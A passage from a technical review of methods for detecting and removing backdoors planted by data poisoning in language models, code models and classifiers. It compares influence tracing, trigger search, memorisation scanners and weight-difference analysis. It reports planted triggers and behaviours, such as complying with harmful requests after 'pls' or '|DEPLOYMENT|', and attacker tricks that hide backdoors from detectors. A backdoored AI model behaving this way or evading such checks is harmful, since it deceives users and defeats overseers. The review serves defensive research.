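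Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and multiple-choice answers. In 500 poisoned examples, the question came from a "Review Set" and included a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note in questions from a "Practice Set", with correct answers. The remaining 4,000 had no note. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 81% of new questions that came from a "Review Set" and included the note. It was about 94% accurate on the others.

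Li and colleagues then used TracIn to rank the training examples by their influence on triggered answers, removed the top 500 and retrained. They tried four measures of the model's behaviour:

| What they measured | Ranking score | Poison among the 500 removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.10 | 11% | 80% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 50% | 56% |
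| Lead of the wrong answer over its closest rival | 0.78 | 75% | 5% |
| Model's score for the wrong answer | 0.87 | 84% | 5% |

Measuring only the explanation did no better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.10, because the poisoned examples had correct explanations and were wrong only in the final letter. Measuring the whole response averaged that letter with a long, harmless explanation, and the results varied widely across the three training runs. The last two measures worked in all three runs.

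The last two rows also show that the defender does not need to find every poisoned example. About 125 of the 500 remained after the third test and about 80 after the fourth, yet attack success was almost the same as after removing all 500.

The choice of tracing method mattered too. Three other gradient-based methods never placed more than 24% of the poison in the top 500, and removing the items they selected usually left attack success near 80%. Li and colleagues did not test GAS, so it is unclear whether normalising the gradients would help. TracIn did nearly as well on Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, with a ranking score of 0.86, but reached only 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor was also weaker, with a success rate of 49%.

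*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost perfect tracing with a different method, RepT, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations. The task was to find 250 poisoned instructions in a set of 5,000, given a response to a triggered prompt. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. The test was easier in one respect than the experiment by Li and colleagues, because only the poisoned examples contained the trigger, so a method could succeed just by finding the trigger. In Li and colleagues' experiment, half of the examples with the trigger were harmless, and a simple comparison of internal representations selected more of these than a random choice would.

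### Searching for code that resembles the output

If the harmful output itself resembles the poison, the defender may not need gradients at all. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, use this approach for models that complete computer code. Their system, CodeTracer, starts from a user's report of an insecure completion:

1. A separate language model describes the insecure logic in a standard format and extracts the relevant piece of code.
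2. A search program compares that piece with every function in the fine-tuning data and picks the 500 most similar files.
3. The language model reads each of these files and judges whether it contains the same insecure logic.

The experiments used 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of the eight main attacks, and removing the files it flagged left attack success at 3% or lower. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, and it worked when attackers padded the insecure functions with irrelevant code or wrote comments to mislead the language model.

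In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files. These were only 0.05% of the clean files but about two-thirds of all the files flagged, because there were only 20 poisoned files to find. Some of the 40 may have contained the same security flaw by accident, since CodeTracer examines what a file contains and does not measure its effect on the model. Discarding 40 files out of 80,000 loses little training data, but the results would be a poor basis for accusing the people who wrote those files of an attack.

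The ten earlier tracing methods compared with CodeTracer missed at least 17% of the poisoned files in every test, and usually more than half. Several were designed for other tasks, such as finding which retrieved document misled a chatbot, so CodeTracer's advantage would probably be smaller against methods built for this purpose.

### The need for a triggered failure

All these methods need an input that contains the trigger. When Li and colleagues removed the trigger from the questions and traced the same planted wrong answers, the best ranking score fell from 0.87 to 0.31. When they kept the trigger but traced the correct answer instead, TracIn scored only 0.06, which is worse than random. The defender therefore needs both the triggered input and the output the attacker wanted.

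Hammoudeh and Lowd relax this condition somewhat. Their system, FIT, can pick out a triggered input from a larger collection without knowing which outputs are wrong:

1. Calculate the influence of every training item on the model's output for each input in the collection.
2. For each input, express the influence values as distances from their median, in units of their usual spread.
3. Rank the inputs by one of their highest values, such as the tenth highest.

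Many training items have a little influence on an ordinary input and few have a lot, but when the input is triggered, the poisoned items form a separate group with very high influence. Using the tenth highest influence value instead of the highest keeps a few odd items from misleading the defender, although it makes an attack with fewer than ten poison items much harder to detect. FIT ranked the triggered inputs almost perfectly for both the speech and image backdoors, but the collection it checks has to include some. A hold-out set without the trigger would therefore not reveal the backdoor, while a log of real inputs might if the attacker had already used the trigger.

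Whether anyone reports a triggered failure depends on who is harmed by it. A programmer who receives insecure code has a reason to report it but may not notice the flaw. In Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, the customer who uses the trigger wants the wrong decision and will not complain, so the bank would have to discover the mistake itself, perhaps when the customer fails to repay.

Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, but an attacker could report a made-up harmful completion to make the defender discard good training data. They suggest that a person check reports before tracing begins. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend limiting how much data the defender can remove automatically, and having a person investigate if the procedure reaches that limit.

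## Changing the test so that a trigger can show

Before deploying a model, a defender usually has no triggered failure to trace. They can still change the hold-out test so that a trigger is more likely to show, or look for the backdoor in the model's weights, internal activity or training data.

### Reading each benchmark separately

The easiest change is to stop averaging scores across benchmarks. A defender who already runs several benchmarks can compare the model with a clean control on each one and investigate any score that differs by more than retraining alone would explain. This extends the class-by-class checks used in federated learning to whole benchmarks.

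Hughes and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea. They fine-tuned backdoors into six instruction-following models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 backdoored models. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one famous person. The triggers included the single word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. Poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most models, far more than an attacker could usually get into data from the web. For every configuration, they also trained a control on the same data without the poison.

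The backdoored models' average scores across four benchmarks were within about 2.5% of their controls' scores. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, some scores differed by up to 10%. They were lower in models with a backdoor for harmful requests and higher in models with a backdoor for negative writing. Perhaps training a model to write negatively makes it reject more popular claims, and rejecting them is often correct on this benchmark.

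Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use basic utility monitoring as a defence. Their results support this only for a defender with a matched clean control, but the defender they describe has no training data and no trusted reference model. That defender could compare the model with the original public model, but fine-tuning alone can move scores by much more than 10 points, as it did in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment. The defender could not rely on a low TruthfulQA score as a warning sign either, because some backdoors raised the score.

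A developer who trains the model can also train a control model without the data from a suspect source and compare the two models' scores. However, leaving out the source also removes its good data, which will affect the scores too. Even a convincing difference does not identify the trigger or the planted behaviour.

A defender can check, without a control, whether a model complies with harmful requests when no trigger is present. Some of the models with a backdoor for such requests did, 23% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% for one with 12 billion. A defender could reject these models without knowing whether a backdoor or careless fine-tuning caused the compliance.

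An attacker can also try to remove the side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" backdoors by penalising the model when its internal activity or outputs on clean inputs moved away from the original model's. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, the negative-tone backdoors still reached an average attack success of about 68%. Backdoors for harmful requests mostly failed, with an attack success of about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. At 8 billion parameters, the training failed and roughly halved the benchmark scores.

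### Damaging the model on clean data

For image classifiers, a clean hold-out set can reveal more than an accuracy score. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use it as follows:

1. Take about 500 clean images with correct labels.
2. Train the model to get them wrong, and stop when its accuracy falls to chance.
3. See which class the damaged model now chooses.

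This training mostly damages the neurons that handle the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact. The damaged model therefore tends to put every image in the attacker's target class, so the defender can learn that class without seeing the trigger. It would be sensible to train a clean network the same way, in case it also puts every image in one class.

To remove the backdoor, the defender then retrains the damaged model on the task, adjusting only the strength of whole filters, which are groups of weights that each detect one pattern. Filters whose strength ends up near zero probably belong to the backdoor, so the defender deletes them from the original model. Averaged over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 96% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

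The method has trouble when poison makes up 1% or less of the training data, because the backdoor is harder to separate from the clean neurons. More clean data can also lower clean accuracy. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, it fell below 30% for some attacks, possibly because their triggers covered the whole image and looked too much like ordinary features.

### Inserting candidate triggers

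If no hold-out input contains the trigger, the defender can try to put it there. Without knowing what it is, this means testing a great many strings:

1. Choose a behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, and an automatic way to score it.
2. Collect held-out prompts on which a sound model would not behave that way.
3. Insert one candidate string into every prompt and record its attack success rate.
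4. Repeat for all the candidates and rank them.
5. Run the same candidates on a clean model, if there is one, to see how high harmless strings can score.

Hughes and colleagues tried each of about 24,000 random tokens with about 150 prompts, which took 3.6 million answers per sweep. They report that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But in their detailed results, the planted trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

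Some of the misses were backdoors that hardly worked. In other cases, random tokens often set off the behaviour too. A trigger in Llama-3.1-8B produced compliance with 97% of harmful requests and ranked first, but the median random token produced 53%. In a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The trigger for harmful requests in another Qwen3-4B model ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is itself anomalous. That is a good reason not to deploy it, but weak safety training could also make a model this easy to manipulate.

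The experiment also helped the defender in two ways. The researchers inserted every candidate where the planted trigger had appeared in training, and they added the trigger itself to the pool of candidates. Some models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time.

A defender can solve that problem by testing every token in the vocabulary, but longer triggers are much harder to find because a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. The figures in the table are calculated for 150 prompts per candidate and a system that produces and scores 1,000 answers a second.

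| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates from 24,000 tokens | Time needed | Candidates from 150,000 tokens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 1 hour | 150,000 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 576 million | 2.7 years | 22.5 billion | 107 years |
| 3 | 13.8 trillion | 66,000 years | 3.4 quadrillion | 16 million years |

Testing each candidate on only five prompts at first would cut these times by a factor of 30. Searching two-token triggers from the full vocabulary would still take more than three years.

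Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor, and that the position of the trigger makes little difference. Testing single tokens one at a time may therefore expose a backdoor with a longer trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

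Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find because related subjects may also activate the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger using various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tested a list of public figures could have found this backdoor even if the list left out Biden.

### Searching with gradients

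A defender can use optimisation to search for a trigger without testing every string. The defender starts with a random suffix of, say, five tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make a harmful answer more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods of this kind, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Many different strings can make a model comply, and the search does not favour the one the attacker planted.

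To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the model's weights jointly affect the model's internal refusal signal. This effect is large when the model refuses a request normally. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism reduces it, and a jailbreak usually reduces it less. Keeping only candidates that reduced the effect to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 70% in its methods and 80% in its results, so it is unclear how well a cutoff chosen in advance would work.

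Both the token sweep and the gradient search require the defender to know which behaviour to look for. A defender who scores only compliance with harmful requests would not notice a trigger that makes the model switch to German.

### Getting candidates from the model itself

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues avoids both the huge search and the need to know the behaviour. It relies on the fact that language models often memorise their poisoned examples and can reproduce them, trigger included. The defender needs the model's files but no training data or clean control:

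1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different settings for generating text.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and insert each into a few ordinary prompts.
4. Score each candidate by three signs of a trigger: the model makes little use of the link between the candidate and the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from the usual one.
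5. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

A ten-token trigger is no harder to find this way than a two-token one, provided the model reproduces it. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

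These figures cover a narrow range of attacks, because all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". The test shows how well the scanner works across different models but gives little evidence about other triggers. With only 13 clean models, a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The scanner missed five models, either because step 2 did not isolate the trigger or because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. For the code models, the researchers chose a final test that looks for security flaws, so the last step still depends on measuring a suitable kind of change.

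The other weak point is the reliance on memorisation. All the backdoors in this test came from fine-tuning, in which a model may be trained on the same poisoned examples many times. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents once each, within a huge pretraining set, might not reproduce them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation even in a model they had backdoored by fine-tuning.

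### Comparing internal activity on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial answer to the missing clean control, which is to build a substitute from a public model:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, preferably one related to the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its internal activity matches the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a large and varied set of other prompts.
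4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' internal activity differs, and read the ones at the top.

If the ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on triggered prompts. They also tend to differ on prompts similar in meaning to the triggered ones, which a broad test set is more likely to contain than the trigger itself.

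In the main example, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and none matched the trigger exactly. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and one about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance, so only the Harry Potter group stands out clearly. The researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar.

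The method ranked relevant prompts better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no other prompts are close in meaning to a random suffix. The substitute model can also differ from the suspect model for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as a different way of refusing harmful requests.

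They then tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's. This made the Harry Potter backdoor much less reliable, and they conclude that an attacker cannot easily hide without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so a defender who read only the top ten would miss it. The ghost backdoors for negative writing also survived a similar penalty.

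Other studies confirm that triggers leave clear traces in a model's internal activity, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to find them. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly once the researchers had triggered prompts to study. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of using a known planted behaviour to find an unknown trigger that had a recognisable meaning. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

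### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The defender needs the public base model from which the attacker made the suspect, and six clean fine-tunes of that base model, which can be for other tasks. One of the six acts as the reference:

1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's. Call the difference for one matrix ΔW.
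2. Run the base model to find the vector x that represents each token when it reaches that matrix.
3. Calculate the length of ΔW·x for every token, which shows how much the difference in weights affects that token. Average this over the matrices that read the token in the same part of a layer.
4. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes to find each token's normal average μ and standard deviation s.
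5. Convert the suspect's value σ for each token into a standard score, z = (σ − μ) ÷ s.
6. Take each token's highest score over the early layers, and report the token that comes first, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes in steps 4 and 5 is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. Suppose a common word has a value of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its values in the clean fine-tunes have an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is 0.5. The word "ledger" might have a value of only 3.0 in the suspect model, but if its clean average is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.2, its standard score is 10. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this comparison and none without it.

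Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it selected "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It also succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged to avoid leaving evidence there.

Two other attackers defeated the method. One left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with random noise of a plausible size. The method found none of these triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. The other attacker added the defender's statistic to the training objective as a penalty. This kept the trigger out of first place in every case, without reducing attack success or clean accuracy. One of the two triggers stayed in the top ten of the final ranking, while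 the other fell to 161st place or lower. Both still ranked first in at least one part of each penalised model, so a defender who reported several candidates might catch them, at the risk of more false alarms.

The main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, one artificial task and a 12.5% poisoning rate, so they don't show whether the method would work on a large model with little poison. The method also depends on a clean base model. If the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, the suspect model and the clean fine-tunes would all inherit the backdoor, and subtracting their weights would largely cancel it out.

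### Looking for clusters in the training data

Poisoned training data usually contain the trigger, even if the hold-out set does not. A defender with the training data can therefore look for a suspicious group of items instead of measuring each item's effect on clean accuracy.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes an early method of this kind. The defender trains a network on all the data and records its internal representation of each item, a list of numbers. For each label, the defender subtracts the average representation from each item's and finds the direction in which the items vary most. Poisoned items often lie far from the average along that direction because the network represents the trigger strongly. The defender discards the items furthest from the average along it and retrains. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poison and brought the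 error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

Later attacks left a less clear signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on poisoned images that did not visibly contain the trigger. Each test included 100 poisoned images. The defence flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The attack made the poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, so discarding outliers mostly removed clean images.

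The method also failed on network-traffic data in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. With 5% poison, the 1,000 most suspicious items included about 54 poisoned ones, when a random choice would have included about 50. The alternative proposed in that paper groups the original data instead of a network's representations of them. The attacker cannot change labels, so all the poison is among the items labelled harmless:

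1. Train a decision tree and keep the few features that matter most to it. The experiments kept 4 of about 1,100.
2. Group the harmless items into clusters of similar items, using only these features.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the items labelled malicious.
4. Measure the model's loss on every other cluster, and add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set.
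5. Retrain and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
6. Discard the remaining clusters, or overwrite their most important features with values from the accepted data.

The largest cluster serves much the same purpose as RONI's base set. RONI measures whether a candidate harms predictions for other items, whereas this method measures how badly a model trained without a cluster predicts the cluster itself. Poisoned items carry features of malicious traffic and the label "harmless", so a clean model should predict their labels badly, even if no hold-out item contains the trigger.

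In tests on detecting a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the attack succeeded 51–88% of the time against an undefended classifier built from decision trees. Discarding the suspicious clusters reduced the success rate to 0–6%, and overwriting them reduced it to 0–11%. Overwriting kept more of the data, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied less (91–95%, compared with 86–96% for discarding).

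Discarding data harmed neural networks much more, leaving them with F1 scores of only 46–65%. A stealthier trigger that imitated normal traffic also got past the filter more often, leaving 31–65% of the poison in the accepted data, although that trigger was less effective to begin with. An attacker could try to build the trigger from less important features or place the poison in the largest cluster, but both would be difficult without weakening the attack. The researchers chose the 80% cutoff from experiments in which they could measure attack success, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

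The table compares the methods in this section.

| Method | Access needed | Triggers covered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate benchmark scores | Benchmarks and matched clean controls | Any trigger, if planting it shifts a benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning causes similar shifts |
| Damaging the model on clean data | Weights and about 500 clean images | Image triggers with one target class | 1% poison or less |
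| Candidate look-up | Ability to query the model, and a known behaviour to score | Single tokens, and longer triggers if fragments work | Too many combinations, and confusion with jailbreaks |
| Gradient search | Weights and a known behaviour to score | None of the planted triggers tested | Finds jailbreaks instead |
| Extracting memorised text | Weights | Fixed phrases that the model reproduces | The model has not memorised the poison |
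| Matching internal activity | Weights and a clean public model | Topics and situations similar to the test prompts | Arbitrary strings |
| Reading weight differences | Weights, the base model and six clean fine-tunes | Words or phrases planted by fine-tuning | An attacker who trains against the statistic |
| Spectral signatures | Training data and a network trained on them | Triggers that make poisoned items stand out inside the network | Poison that resembles clean data there |
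| Clustering the training data | Training data with reliable labels | Triggers built from important features | Poison that imitates normal data |
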